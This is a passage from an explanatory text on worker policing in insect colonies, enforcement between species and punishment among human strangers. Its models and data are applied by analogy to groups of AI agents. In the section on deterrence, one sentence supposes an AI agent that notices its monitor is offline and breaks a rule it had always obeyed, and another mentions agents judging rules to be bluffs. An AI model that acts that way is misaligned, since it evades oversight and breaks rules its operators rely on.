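Cape honeybee workers in South Africa gain no relatedness benefit from policing, because they can lay unfertilised eggs that develop into females, and a worker is as closely related to these females as to the queen's daughters. Pirk, Neumann and Ratnieks nevertheless found, in *Cape honeybees, Apis mellifera capensis, police worker-laid eggs*, that workers remove these eggs. This supports the efficiency hypothesis, although Cape bees may have inherited the habit from ancestors that laid male eggs and kept it because it does little harm.

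### A model of the genes

Olejarz and colleagues examined how far the threshold of two mates depends on the assumption that policing leaves the colony's output unchanged. They considered a new gene that causes every worker carrying it to engage in policing. While the gene is rare, it matters in only two kinds of colony. In one, the queen carries one copy and half of her workers inherit it. In the other, one of her k mates carries it and 1/k of the workers inherit it.

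For a queen that mates once, the gene can spread if

E½ × E1 × (Q½ + Q1)/2 > 2 − E½ − E1 × (1 − Q1)

where E is the colony's output compared with a colony that has no police, Q is the share of males that are the queen's sons, and the subscripts give the fraction of workers that police. Suppose the queen produces 99% of the males when half the workers police and 100% when they all do. If policing does not change output, the left side is 0.995 and the right side is 1, so the gene dies out. But if output rises by 0.1% when half police and by 0.31% when all do, the left side becomes 0.9991 and the right side 0.9990, and the gene spreads.

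Small losses also matter when the queen mates three times. In one of their examples, policing fails to spread because it lowers output by 0.1% when a third of the workers police and by 0.21% when half do. With two mates, any rise in output lets the gene for policing spread and any fall prevents it. Since policing almost certainly has some effect on output, they conclude that the traditional rule is fragile.

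The relatedness argument can withstand larger changes in output in some colonies than in others. In the first example, half a police force is nearly as effective as a full one. If half a force gave the queen only 75% of the males, and the increase in output were still roughly proportional to the number of police, full policing would have to raise output by almost 7% before the gene could spread under single mating. Olejarz and colleagues call for careful measurements of both the queen's share of males and colony output.

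The model also produces cases in which policing spreads under single mating but not under double mating, the reverse of the usual prediction. This happens only when output changes unevenly as the number of police grows, for example by falling when half the workers police and rising when all of them do. These cases disappear when the gene changes behaviour only slightly. Olejarz and colleagues' analysis of gradual change shows that, from any given level of policing, a small increase needs a large enough gain in output to spread under single mating, needs only some gain under double mating, and can spread despite a loss under triple mating. This ordering matches the table above.

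The main published reply concerns a companion model of when workers would evolve to give up laying voluntarily. Olejarz, Allen and colleagues (2015) presented that model in *The evolution of non-reproductive workers in insect colonies with haplodiploid genetics* and found that having a queen that mated only once did not consistently help. In *Monogamy promotes altruistic sterility in insect societies*, Davies and Gardner (2018) answered that the model allowed only genes that make a worker either fully sterile or not sterile. They added genes with intermediate effects and generated 100,000 random relationships between sterility and colony output. Excluding cases where a worker's sterility harmed other workers, they found 10,304 relationships under which sterility could evolve only with single mating, and none under which it could evolve only with double mating.

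This reply suggests that surprising results from either model may depend on mutations with large effects, but it does not overturn the policing model, which already includes genes of small effect. Davies and Gardner also point out that single mating should encourage workers to voluntarily give up laying eggs but discourage them from policing one another.

The two camps also disagree about whether inclusive fitness theory predicted policing. The theory credits each individual with its effects on relatives' reproduction, weighted by relatedness. Ratnieks and colleagues call policing one of its successful predictions. Olejarz and colleagues reply that the calculations of 1987 and 1988 tracked genes directly and never used the theory. This disagreement does not affect the arithmetic of relatedness, and both sides accept that output matters too.

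### What policing costs

Policing takes time that workers could spend on building or feeding, and biologists have few reliable measurements of how much the colony loses as a result. The loss may be small if workers find illicit eggs while cleaning cells, as Ratnieks assumed in 1988, and an eaten egg returns some of its nutrients to the colony. Once enough workers are checking the cells, additional ones waste effort and make more mistakes.

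The most obvious mistake a policing worker can make is to eat one of the queen's eggs. In early honeybee experiments, workers destroyed about 50% of the queen's eggs, but the researchers had moved the eggs with forceps, mostly into unrelated colonies. In *Killing and replacing queen-laid eggs*, Kärcher and Ratnieks (2014) left the eggs where the queen had laid them. Over two days of the three-day egg stage, workers removed 9.6% of her eggs in the cells for males and 4.1% in the cells for workers. The queen replaced the missing eggs within three days in 85% of the male cells and 61% of the worker cells. Researchers also moved eggs in the wasp and hornet experiments, so the losses of queen-laid eggs measured there may be too high.

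Even a low error rate leads to many mistakes when most eggs are legitimate. Of the 1,000 male honeybee eggs in the earlier calculation, 930 came from the queen and 70 from workers. At an error rate of 9.6%, workers would wrongly remove about 89 of the queen's eggs, more than the 69 worker-laid eggs they would rightly remove. The queen would replace all but about 13 of the 89. If one of her eggs also fills each cell that held a worker's egg, a policing worker gains 6.9 from the 69 exchanges, at 0.10 each, and loses about 3.3 from the 13 empty cells, at 0.25 each. Policing therefore still benefits her on relatedness alone. If the queen replaced none of the 89, the loss would be about 22, and policing would not benefit the worker without a gain in output. The bees' policing is therefore worthwhile partly because mistakes are easily corrected.

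Even if policing workers do more than remove dead eggs, they would lose less by policing if worker-laid eggs were somewhat less likely to hatch than the queen's. When the queen has mated once, a worker is related by 0.375 to another worker's son, and the egg that would produce him is worth less to her than a queen-laid male egg if its chance of survival is less than two-thirds as high. But lower survival is unlikely to be the main reason for policing in hornets, since workers in queenless colonies left most worker-laid eggs alone.

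### A counterpart of relatedness in AI agents

Two AI agents can have conflicting interests even if they are copies of the same model. The purchasing agent and the supplier's agent described earlier could have identical weights, the numbers a model acquires in training, and still negotiate for different prices. Identical weights make two agents more alike than any two bees in a colony, but weights don't work like genes. If they did, the relatedness between copies would be 1 and they would have no conflict of interest.

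Genes give relatives a common interest because natural selection favours genes that cause more copies of themselves to be made. A gene that leads a worker to protect her brothers spreads through the copies her brothers carry. But when two copies of a model negotiate with each other, helping the other copy does not normally make their shared weights more common, and neither agent necessarily has a goal that concerns those weights. Developers could create something closer to kinship by selecting models for how well groups of copies perform together, but the common interest would then come from the training and not from the identical weights.

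The nearest counterpart of relatedness is overlap in goals, meaning how much an agent values another's gains compared with its own. Suppose an agent can stop a violation by spending 1 token, which saves two other agents 5 tokens each and brings the enforcer nothing. Hamilton's rule applies with b = 10 and c = 1, so the agent has a reason to act if it values the others' tokens more than a tenth as much as its own.

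Whether an agent enforces a rule also depends on how much its goals overlap with the offender's. Suppose a violation would gain the offender 8 tokens and lose the victims 10, and the enforcer values the offender's tokens at 0.5 each and the victims' at 0.3. To the enforcer, the offender's gain is worth 4 and the victims' loss only 3, so it does better to let the violation pass. Worker bees face the same trade-off. They are more closely related if their mother mated once than if she mated ten times, and this gives them a reason to tolerate one another's eggs. Making agents care more about one another would therefore not necessarily make them stricter. They need to care more about the victims than about the offender, which means they have to care about people when the victims are people.

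The efficiency hypothesis has a counterpart that doesn't require agents to share any goals. In the four-player game, each contributor loses 5 tokens when one player free-rides, so a contributor who could end the free-riding by spending 1 token would gain even if it cared about no one else. An operator may find it easier to give agents a share in the group's output than to find out what they value, but the share has to be large enough. If 100 players split the doubled pot, each of the others loses only 0.2 tokens a round to one free-rider, and a player would need at least five rounds of renewed cooperation to recover the 1 token it spent.

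Overlap in goals is also harder to measure than relatedness, which biologists can calculate from DNA. A researcher could offer an agent repeated chances to protect another, each requiring a larger sacrifice, and note when it refuses, but the agent might choose differently outside the test. Agents that meet as strangers would know even less about how much their goals overlap, and like the Saxon wasps, they could not adjust their policing to a relationship they cannot detect.

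## How policing restrains workers, and when it is relaxed

Worker policing destroys eggs that workers have laid, but it may also make laying so unrewarding that most workers never start. Wenseleers and colleagues call this restraint acquiescence. When a worker refrains from laying only because her eggs would fail, her restraint is an example of enforced altruism. The evidence that policing deters laying comes from a model, comparisons between species, and colonies in which policing weakens or stops.

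### When laying stops paying

The 2004 model weighs what a worker gains by laying against what she loses. It uses four quantities:

- r, the average relatedness among workers, which is 0.75 if the queen has mated once and 0.3 if she has mated ten times
- n, the number of workers in the colony
- q, the number of male eggs the queen lays for every one that a laying worker lays
- S, the survival of worker-laid eggs relative to queen-laid eggs, so that the effectiveness of policing is 1 − S

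The model assumes that a laying worker does no other work. It also holds the level of policing fixed, so it can show how workers respond to policing but not how policing arose.

Imagine a colony in which no worker lays. If one worker starts, her sons replace a fraction S/q of the queen's sons. She gains 1/4 from each replacement, because her relatedness is 1/2 to a son and 1/4 to a brother. Her lost labour costs the colony 1/n of its output, which consists of males related to her by 1/4 and new queens related to her by r. Laying therefore pays only if

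S/q × 1/4 > 1/n × (1/4 + r)

Therefore, no worker gains by laying if S is below q(1 + 4r)/n. For the honeybee, Wenseleers and colleagues use r = 0.3, n = 35,000 and q = 25. This gives 25 × 2.2 / 35,000, or about 0.0016, so policing must destroy more than 99.8% of worker-laid eggs to remove the incentive completely.

If policing is weaker than that, some workers lay. Their share settles at the level where a worker would gain nothing by becoming slightly more or less likely to lay:

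X* = [−B + √(B² − 4AC)] / 2A

where

A = 2n²S²(1 + r)

B = 2S[q(1 + n − r + 4nr) − n(n − 1)(1 − r)S]

C = q[q(1 + 4r) − nS]

In a large colony without policing, the predicted share of workers that lay eggs is very close to (1 − r)/(1 + r), which is 14% for a queen with one mate, 33% for two and 54% for ten. Kinship alone should therefore keep many workers from laying, but far fewer than the 99.9% or more that refrain in a honeybee colony. The table applies the full formula to the honeybee and to the European hornet, for which the model uses r = 0.67, n = 400 and q = 2.5.

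| Worker-laid eggs destroyed, relative to the queen's | Predicted share of honeybee workers that lay | Predicted share of hornet workers that lay |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 54% | 19% |
| 90% | 53% | 15% |
| 95% | 52% | 11% |
| 99% | 47% | 0% |
| 99.8% | 14% | 0% |
| 99.9% | 0% | 0% |

Policing must be almost perfect before it has much effect on the honeybee prediction. If half of 35,000 workers laid and policing destroyed 99% of their eggs, the surviving worker eggs would still outnumber the queen's male eggs by 175 to 25. Each laying worker would then compete mainly with other laying workers, whose eggs are just as likely to be destroyed as hers. The threshold is also stricter in the honeybee because each worker contributes so little to the colony's output.

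At the honeybee's measured policing effectiveness of about 98.4%, the formula predicts that 49% of workers should lay, but fewer than 0.1% do. The value of q may explain much of this gap. About 25 workers in a colony of 35,000 have active ovaries, and workers lay about 7% of the male eggs. If those 25 lay all of them, the queen lays more than 300 times as many male eggs as each of them does, rather than the assumed 25 times. The threshold then falls to about 98%, close to the measured figure. The model gives good reason to think that policing can produce near-total restraint, but its exact predictions depend heavily on quantities that biologists know only roughly.

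### Ten species compared

If policing restrains workers, fewer of them should lay eggs in species where policing is more effective. Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006) tested this in *Enforced altruism in insect societies*, using the honeybee and nine species of wasp. These were the only species for which anyone had measured relatedness, policing and the share of workers that lay eggs.

Researchers measured policing effectiveness in two ways. The first compared how many worker-laid and queen-laid eggs survived in the same colonies. For the filmed tree wasp colonies, this gives an effectiveness of 1 − 9.3/96, or 90%. The second compared the parentage of male eggs with that of grown males. Tree wasp workers laid 1.85 male eggs for each one the queen laid, but only 0.11 workers' sons survived for each of hers, a fall of 94%. The study used the average, 92%. To find out how many workers were laying,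 researchers dissected them and counted those with an egg in the ovary at least half the size of a mature one.

| Species | Relatedness among workers | Policing effectiveness | Workers laying, with a queen | Workers laying, without a queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | 0.30 | 98.4% | 0.07% | 36.4% |
| German wasp | 0.46 | 100% | 1.6% | 31.7% |
| Common wasp | 0.51 | 100% | 1.0% | 29.7% |
| Red wasp | 0.58 | 72.3% | 9.2% | 20.0% |
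| Saxon wasp | 0.62 | 87.5% | 11.9% | 12.1% |
| Tree wasp | 0.68 | 92.2% | 9.3% | 14.3% |
| European hornet | 0.68 | 98.0% | 2.8% | 11.6% |
| Norwegian wasp | 0.71 | 94.1% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Median wasp | 0.71 | 92.6% | 5.7% | 11.3% |
| Asian paper wasp | 0.75 | 41.4% | 32.0% | 26.0% |

In colonies with a queen, a smaller share of workers laid eggs in species with more effective policing (correlation −0.94, p = 0.00004). The correlation remained strong when Wenseleers and Ratnieks accounted for how the species are related. It also does not depend on the Asian paper wasp, which had the weakest policing and the most laying. Ranking the other nine species by each measure gives a correlation of about −0.88.

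If workers refrained from laying eggs mainly to help close relatives, and not because of coercion, fewer should lay where relatedness is higher. In colonies with a queen, more workers laid where relatedness was higher (correlation 0.82). In colonies without a queen, which do not police, fewer did (correlation −0.79). Kinship therefore does seem to restrain workers, but policing hides its effect, because closely related workers have less reason to police one another.

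A correlation across ten species cannot show whether effective policing makes laying rare or rare laying makes policing effective. Police may remove a larger share of the eggs when there are few to find. Relatedness and policing effectiveness were also correlated with each other (−0.60), which makes it hard to say how much each contributes. Workers in some species might also lay less because their bodies are less suited to it. Wenseleers and Ratnieks checked whether laying was rarer where queens are much larger than workers, and found a correlation of −0.60 that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). In colonies without a queen, the correlation almost vanished (−0.09), which suggests that the workers were physically able to lay.

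Some of the measurements depend on very few eggs. In the hornet, only one of 79 worker-laid eggs survived. If a second had survived, the measured effectiveness of policing would have dropped from 98% to 96%, below the 97.7% at which the model predicts that no hornet worker should lay.

### Larvae that could become queens

Similar evidence comes from bee larvae. A female larva usually passes on more of her genes as a queen than as a worker. Ratnieks and Wenseleers report a calculation that about 56% of honeybee larvae would develop into queens if they could choose. Only about 0.01% do, because the adult workers control their food.

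In *Melipona*, a genus of stingless bees, workers have no such control. Queens are no bigger than workers, and both grow up in identical closed cells with similar supplies of food. Theory predicts that 20% of females will become queens, and the observed share is between 5% and 20%. A colony needs only one or two new queens a year, and workers soon kill the rest.

*Schwarziana quadripunctata*, another stingless bee, rears full-sized queens in special large cells. Only 0.6% of larvae in worker cells become dwarf queens instead of workers. Dwarfs make up 86% of the queens reared but head only 22% of colonies, partly because workers kill most of them. Wenseleers and colleagues calculate from these figures that a dwarf's chance of heading a colony is 4.6% of a normal queen's.

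This contrast is strong evidence for coercion because stingless bee queens typically mate once, so relatedness is about the same in both cases. It also shows that severe punishment does not necessarily deter. *Melipona* workers kill nearly all surplus queens, but every queen comes from the same kind of cell and faces about the same risk. A *Schwarziana* larva in a worker cell faces much worse odds than one in a queen cell. The model's S measures this kind of difference by comparing the survival of workers' eggs with that of the queen's.

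### Deterrence without calculation

According to a page on the University of Sussex's *Conflict resolution* research, worker policing in honeybees is so effective that it acts as a deterrent. In theory, this does not require a worker to foresee that her eggs will be eaten, or to have lost an egg or seen another bee lose one. Where nestmates eat nearly all worker-laid eggs, a gene that makes workers quick to lay wastes their labour and produces few sons. Genes that make workers hold back therefore become more common, and after many generations few workers try to lay.

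Some ants do respond to punishment within their own lifetimes. Ratnieks and Wenseleers describe species whose workers attack an egg-laying nestmate, which can make her ovaries shrink.

AI agents that can reason about penalties differ from both because they can obey a rule they read a moment ago, without having suffered the penalty or gone through generations of selection. But their behaviour depends on what they believe about enforcement. In the four-player game, a free-rider gains 5 tokens and loses 6 if two others sanction it. An agent that puts the chance of this at 70% expects to lose 4.2 tokens, so it free-rides even if the true chance is 95% and the expected loss is 5.7. Bees don't have to estimate enforcement, because natural selection responds to how many eggs workers actually destroy. An AI agent may also decide that a rule is a bluff, as some did in experiments described later.

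Reasoning also helps an agent find opportunities to break rules. A worker's restraint evolved under the average conditions of many colonies, and she can depart from it only in response to a cue, such as the loss of the queen, that has reliably signalled an opportunity over many generations. An agent could read its instructions, notice that the monitor is offline this afternoon, and break a rule it had always obeyed.

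Training an AI model is closer to natural selection. If developers penalise a behaviour during training, the model may avoid it later even when it would not be penalised. The restraint then depends less on current policing, though it may not extend to situations unlike those in training.

### After the queen is lost

A honeybee colony that has lost its queen and cannot replace her will die out, but its workers first rear a last batch of males. Policing stops, which fits the relatedness explanation, since there are no more queen's sons for the workers to protect. In the colonies used for the 2006 comparison, egg-laying by workers peaked 31 days after researchers removed the queen. By then 36% of workers were laying, about 500 times the share in colonies with a queen.

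Ratnieks and Wenseleers use queenless colonies to show how insect societies function without enforcement. Work continues, but the workers lay more eggs than the colony can rear and waste time fighting one another. Ratnieks and Wenseleers say that about 40% of honeybee workers in these colonies lay eggs, which they consider close to the 54% that the theory predicts from kinship alone.

That agreement is looser than it looks, because the 54% is for a colony that has a queen and lacks only policing. In such a colony, each laying worker reduces the number of new queens and males the colony can rear. A colony that has permanently lost its queen cannot rear new queens, so worker laying cannot reduce their number. Losing the queen also removes the chemical signals by which workers recognise that she is present and fertile. The jump in laying therefore reflects several changes, not only the end of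 policing.

In some species, however, workers do not lay more when the queen is gone. Laying hardly changed in the Saxon and Norwegian wasps and was slightly lower in the Asian paper wasp. Policing was already weak in the paper wasp, so its workers had less to gain from the queen's absence. Weak policing does not explain the result in the Norwegian wasp, in which policing destroys about 94% of workers' eggs. Its workers may be unable to adjust their laying when the queen is gone.

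In two Asian honeybees, *Apis florea* and *Apis cerana*, workers enter unrelated queenless colonies, where nobody is policing, and lay eggs. The host colony then spends its last resources on the intruders' sons.

### Growing colonies

Policing can also change while the queen is alive and relatedness stays the same. A young colony needs workers, and males do no work. A worker that lays eggs at this stage slows the colony's growth and threatens its survival, which reduces the number of relatives the colony can rear later. Worker laying does less harm once the colony is large and already rearing males and new queens. A mathematical model of colony growth therefore predicts strict policing in young colonies and looser policing in mature ones.

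Shimoji, Kikuchi and colleagues found this pattern in 2018 in a Japanese ant of the genus *Diacamma*, according to the abstract on AntWiki, an online ant reference. Workers suppressed one another's reproduction while the colony was small, but relaxed their policing in large, mature colonies, where workers produced sons.

*Diacamma* has no separate queen caste. The females look alike, and the one that mates acts as queen. *A real-time feedback system stabilises the regulation of worker reproduction* (Adejumo, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2023) puts the change at about 100 workers, in colonies that range from 20 to 300. The queen also suppresses the workers' egg-laying, by walking among them and spreading a chemical signal through contact. She patrols more as the colony grows, and a computer simulation reproduced this with a simple feedback loop based on how often she meets workers.

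These patrols suggest another reason for the increase in workers' sons. In a large colony, the queen may be unable to reach all the workers, however much she patrols. Workers would then lay more eggs because enforcement had become harder, not because strict enforcement had stopped being worthwhile. But this would not explain why the workers themselves police less, which is the part of the result that best supports the growth model.

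A Florida carpenter ant, *Camponotus floridanus*, does the opposite and polices workers' eggs more strictly as its colonies grow. Moore and Liebig (2010), in *Mechanisms of social regulation change across colony development in an ant*, gave colonies eggs from different sources and counted the survivors after 24 hours. In 15 colonies of 60 to 80 workers, the median survival of worker-laid eggs was 90%. When the colonies had grown to more than 1,000 workers, no worker-laid eggs survived in any of the 15 trials, while the median survival of the queen's eggs was still 100%.

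Workers in the small colonies did not appear to exploit this tolerance. The colonies produced no males, and Moore and Liebig report from unpublished observations that the workers had undeveloped ovaries. They suggest that worker laying harms a young colony so much that workers gain nothing from it, which makes policing unnecessary, but they could not rule out some other form of coercion. Policing might also be too risky at this stage, because a young queen's eggs carry almost the same chemicals as workers' eggs, and policing workers might eat the queen's by mistake.

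The two ants are hard to reconcile with a simple rule that policing is strictest when laying eggs does the most harm. When laying does more harm, workers have more reason to stop others from laying, but also more reason not to lay themselves. If the second effect is large enough, workers don't lay and there is nothing to police. How colonies begin may also matter. A *Diacamma* colony splits off from another with workers already present, while a carpenter ant queen starts alone, so her first few workers have much more influence on whether the colony survives.

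An operator of AI agents might get some restraint without policing by rewarding the agents only for the final result of a long project, because cheating early would endanger most of what they stood to gain. This incentive would weaken as the project neared its end, so the operator would need more enforcement then, whereas *Diacamma* colonies have less policing in their late stage.

### The Saxon wasp

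Two studies disagree about whether Saxon wasps adjust their policing to relatedness. *Facultative worker policing in a wasp* (Foster and Ratnieks, 2000) found a correlation of 0.82 between relatedness and the share of males born to workers in British colonies, as the theory predicted. Some biologists were sceptical, partly because the sample was small.

Bonckaert and colleagues found no such link in Denmark. They had only 11 colonies with a queen, but that was enough for a 96% chance of detecting a correlation as strong as the British one. When they combined the British and Danish colonies, the correlation was −0.02.

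The British result also fits the theory less well than it first appears. Relatedness favours policing only if the queen has more than two effective mates, and the British queens that had mated more than once averaged 1.74. At that average, a worker is slightly more related to another worker's son (about 0.27) than to the queen's (0.25), so on average relatedness gave these workers no reason to police.

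Nest completeness did predict the share of males that were workers' sons in Denmark. Bonckaert and colleagues measured it as the area of a nest's combs, the layers of cells in which wasps rear their young, as a share of their eventual area. None of the males were workers' sons in a nest that was 51% complete, but 64% were in the only finished nest, even though its queen had almost three effective mates and relatedness favoured strict policing. A curve based on completeness alone accounted for 93% of the variation between nests.

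The Danish wasps ate worker-laid eggs whether the queen had mated once or several times. Both the queen and the workers police in this species, and they ate an estimated 53% to 60% of worker-laid eggs. The share seemed to be smaller in more complete nests, which would match the relaxation in *Diacamma*. The estimate assumes that a laying worker produces 1.53 eggs a day at every stage of the nest. If workers in young nests lay fewer, there were fewer eggs to eat, and policing may have relaxed less than estimated.

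The British study did not account for nest stage, so its result could reflect a chance link between nest stage and the queen's mating. Bonckaert and colleagues also say British and Danish wasps may really behave differently. Deciding between these explanations would take a larger British sample that records how complete each nest was.

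## Enforcement between parties that are not kin

Honeybee workers that police one another are sisters or half-sisters, so they share some interests even without policing. AI agents that serve different users may share none. But enforcement also occurs between parties that are not kin, such as plants and bacteria, fish of different species, and human strangers.

### Frank's model

The biologist Steven Frank's model of mutual policing, published in *Nature* in 1995, applies to groups with any degree of relatedness. *Enforcement is central to the evolution of cooperation* (Ågren, Davies and Foster, 2019), a review of enforcement across biology, restates the model in its supplement.

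The model begins with a group that has no policing. Each member has a level of selfishness, z, and the group's average is Z. Selfishness wins a member a larger share of what the group produces, in proportion to z/Z, but it also lowers the group's output from 1 to 1 − Z. A member's reproductive success is therefore

w = (z/Z) × (1 − Z)

A member that becomes slightly more selfish gets a larger share of a smaller total. The two effects balance at

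Z = 1 − R

where R is a member's average relatedness to its group. In a group of clones, R is 1 and nobody is selfish. If R is 0.25, selfishness settles at 0.75 and the group loses three quarters of its potential output.

The group average includes the member itself, so R is above zero even when the members are unrelated. In a group of n unrelated members, R is 1/n, or 0.25 for a group of four.

Frank then lets members police one another. Each puts an effort a into policing, at a cost of C per unit, and the group's average effort is A. Policing divides a fraction A of the output equally and prevents the same fraction of the damage that selfishness would do:

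w = [A − Ca + (1 − A)z/Z] × [1 − (1 − A)Z]

Policing spreads if

C < 1 − R

and then increases until it covers every interaction and selfishness no longer pays. Without policing, each member ends up with R. With full policing, each ends up with 1 − C. Policing therefore spreads exactly when all the members would be better off with it. If C is 0.4, policing raises the success of four strangers from 0.25 each to 0.6. It would lower the success of relatives with an R of 0.75 from 0.75 to 0.6, so it does not spread among them.

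Frank (1996) called it surprising that low relatedness favours policing. It does so because close relatives already restrain themselves, which leaves little damage to prevent, while strangers have a great deal to recover. But replacing kinship with policing uses a lot of resources, and in this example the policed strangers still do worse than the relatives who never police.

Low relatedness also favours policing in honeybees, but there workers police because they are more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons. Frank's model has no queen, and its members gain from policing only because it makes the group more productive, so the model is closer to the efficiency hypothesis.

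### A stake in the group's output

Ågren and colleagues tested how much the spread of policing depends on that gain in output. They adapted the model to molecules that copy themselves inside an early cell, where a molecule that polices gives up some of its own chance to copy itself selfishly. In this version, policing spreads whenever C is below 1, whatever the relatedness, R. But when they removed the effect of policing on the cell's output, so that policing only made the molecules' shares more equal, it could spread only if R were greater than 1, which is impossible.

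A stake in the output may not be enough either. In Frank's formula, a member that polices gives up a fraction of what it would otherwise receive, so it gives up little when selfishness has ruined the group. El Mouden, West and Gardner relaxed this assumption in *The enforcement of cooperation by policing* and found that natural selection favoured policing only at intermediate relatedness.

In a simple version of the model, policing costs a fixed amount c per unit and spreads when R(1 − R) > c. If c is 0.1, R must lie between about 0.11 and 0.89, so strangers would police one another in groups of up to eight. Members of larger groups each receive too little of the output their policing saves, while close relatives have too little selfishness to suppress.

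El Mouden and colleagues also found that full policing cannot evolve unless it recovers everything that selfishness destroys, and that policing persists more easily than it starts. Starting may be less of a problem for AI agents than for animals, because developers can release a whole population of agents that police from the beginning. Developers would still have to keep the burden of policing low or the groups small.

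### Sanctions between species

Soybean roots have small swellings, called nodules, that house bacteria called rhizobia. The bacteria fix nitrogen, meaning they turn nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use, and the plant feeds them. Fixing nitrogen takes energy that the bacteria could use to multiply. Several strains usually live on one plant, so a strain that stops fixing nitrogen can free-ride on the strains that keep the plant healthy.

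The plant cannot reliably keep poor strains out, but it can respond to how well they perform. Ratnieks and Wenseleers include soybeans among their examples of enforced cooperation because of an experiment that forced rhizobia to cheat. The researchers replaced the air around some nodules with a mixture of argon and oxygen, which cut nitrogen fixation to about 1% of normal. They used the same strain throughout, so the bacteria differed only in how much nitrogen they could fix. They treated whole plants, half of a root system or single nodules, and each time compared the treated bacteria with others in ordinary air.

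Bacteria that could not fix nitrogen had about half the reproductive success of those that could. In the single-nodule experiments, the oxygen level inside the affected nodules fell within 48 hours, as did the permeability of the barrier through which oxygen enters, which the plant controls. Lack of nitrogen could in principle have slowed the bacteria directly, but the researchers calculated that even 1% of normal fixation would have let them quadruple during the ten-day experiment.

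*Measured sanctions* (Kiers, Rousseau and Denison, 2006) reported that soybeans also detect differences in how much the bacteria cooperate and punish the less cooperative ones more severely.

*Sanctions and mutualism stability*, by West, Kiers and colleagues, presents a model in which a plant benefits from sanctioning bacteria unrelated to it, because it can direct its resources to the more useful nodules. An enforcer in this position loses little by doing so and keeps the gain, so it has little reason to leave enforcement to others.

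The sanctions are far from perfect, and strains that fix little or no nitrogen are still common in some soils. One reason may be that two strains sometimes share a nodule. The plant cuts oxygen to both, so the presence of a cooperator can protect a cheat.

Ågren and colleagues describe many other partnerships in which one species restrains another. The stronger partner's power usually comes from controlling something the other needs, or from being able to leave.

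| Partners | Offence | Response | Source of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soybean and rhizobia | Bacteria stop fixing nitrogen | Plant reduces their oxygen | Plant controls what enters the nodule |
| Fig tree and fig wasp | Wasp lays eggs without pollinating | Tree aborts the fruit with the larvae inside | Larvae can develop only in the fruit |
| Client fish and cleaner fish | Cleaner bites the client instead of eating its parasites | Client is less likely to return | Client can go elsewhere |
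| Ants and aphids | Aphids supply too little honeydew | Ants leave or eat the aphids | Aphids depend on the ants' protection |
| Bobtail squid and glowing bacteria | Bacteria produce no light | Squid's enzymes harm them | Squid controls the organ where they live |

The squid is the most striking case because each generation picks up new bacteria from the sea and still suppresses almost all their selfish behaviour. The figs, like the ten species of bees and wasps, allow a comparison across species. In fig species that abort unpollinated fruit more readily, more of their wasps carry pollen.

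### How central is enforcement?

Ågren and colleagues conclude that enforcement is central to cooperation at every level of life, from genes to partnerships between species. They give examples and six models of different biological systems. Enforcement evolved in all six models over a wide range of conditions, though it could fail to evolve if enforcing greatly reduced the enforcer's fitness. In three of the models, the enforcer and the offender are unrelated, and the enforcer benefits directly.

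These models leave out new forms of cheating that evolve in response to enforcement. The survey of examples is also biased, as Ågren and colleagues acknowledge, because it can include only systems in which biologists have looked for enforcement.

Ågren and colleagues also define enforcement broadly, as any action that evolves at least partly to reduce selfish behaviour in a cooperative alliance. This includes refusing a partner, and even a flower shape that keeps out insects that take nectar without pollinating. Engelhardt and Taborsky agreed that enforcement is central but objected to this use of the word, and to treating help and harm as the same kind of influence. Ågren and colleagues rejected both objections in a 2020 reply.

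The breadth of the definition matters here because little of the evidence from partnerships between species concerns *mutual* policing. In the soybean, fig and squid partnerships, the host restrains its bacteria or wasps, but they do not restrain one another. These partnerships show that enforcement can work without kinship, but they are better evidence that it works when a powerful host has an interest in the outcome than that it works among equals.

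### When separate organisms merged

Some partners have become so closely joined that they count as one organism. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* (Bourke, 2023) reviews how such mergers contained conflict. Most of the review concerns relatives, such as the cells of a body or the members of an insect colony. Its main case without kinship is the complex cell found in animals, plants and fungi, which arose when one single-celled organism engulfed another. The engulfed cell's descendants are the mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy and still carry some of their own genes.

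Sex created a conflict by bringing mitochondria from two parents into one cell. According to Bourke, inheritance from only one parent resolved it.

One of Ågren and colleagues' models shows how this could have happened. In it, some of the engulfed cells kill rivals from the other parent. This doubles the killers' chance of reaching the next generation, so they spread if the fighting reduces the host's reproductive success by less than half. Once killers are common, those from one parent usually meet killers from the other, and both sets die along with the host cell. A gene in the host's nucleus that destroys one parent's set before they fight can then spread even if it lowers the host's reproductive success, because hosts without it almost always die.

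This solution removes the competition instead of punishing cheats. Frank (2003), in *Repression of competition and the evolution of cooperation*, gives the general principle that when members have little opportunity to compete against their neighbours, they can do better only by making the group more productive. His example is the fair lottery that gives each chromosome an equal chance of entering an egg or sperm. A computing service could apply the same principle by allocating scarce processor time at random. Agents would then gain nothing by exaggerating how urgent their tasks are, so nobody would have to detect the exaggeration.

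Even partners that live and die together cheat. Transposons, stretches of DNA that copy themselves around the genome at their host's expense, make up about half of human DNA. When one invaded American fruit flies, the flies evolved a way to silence it in less than 40 years. Ågren and colleagues argue that a shared fate is too weak to prevent such conflicts, but means that the other genes benefit from suppressing them.

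Bourke also warns that lineages in which conflict became overwhelming may have died out, so the organisms alive today cannot show how often containment failed. The merger behind the complex cell is therefore evidence that unrelated parties can form a lasting union, but not that they are likely to.

### Punishment among human strangers

Human experiments come closer to mutual policing, because the players have equal power. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) reported that players punished free-riders heavily even when it cost them money and brought them no material benefit. The further a player's contribution fell below the group's standard, the more the others punished them.

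Their best-known version, *Altruistic punishment in humans* (2002), put people in groups of four and changed the groups after every round, so that nobody met the same person twice. After seeing what the others contributed, a player could pay one unit to take three from another player, the same price as in the four-player game described earlier. If the punished player then contributed more, the benefit went to strangers in a later group. Contributions fell from round to round when players could not punish and rose when they could.

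In many experiments of this kind, punishment costs the group more than the extra cooperation brings in. In the four-player game, two sanctions cost the enforcers 2 tokens and the offender 6, so the group loses 8. A free-rider who starts contributing adds 10 tokens a round, so the group gains overall only if the offender reforms and the game continues. Some players also punish people who cooperate, and others leave the punishing to someone else.

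Fehr and Gächter attribute the punishment mainly to anger at free-riders. If so, these players enforced cooperation without kinship or profit, but they needed something close to a shared value. They resented free-riding enough to pay to punish it on behalf of people they would never meet. AI agents might copy this behaviour from human writing in their training data, but an agent that cares only about its own task would have no reason to.

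### Police in Swiss cantons

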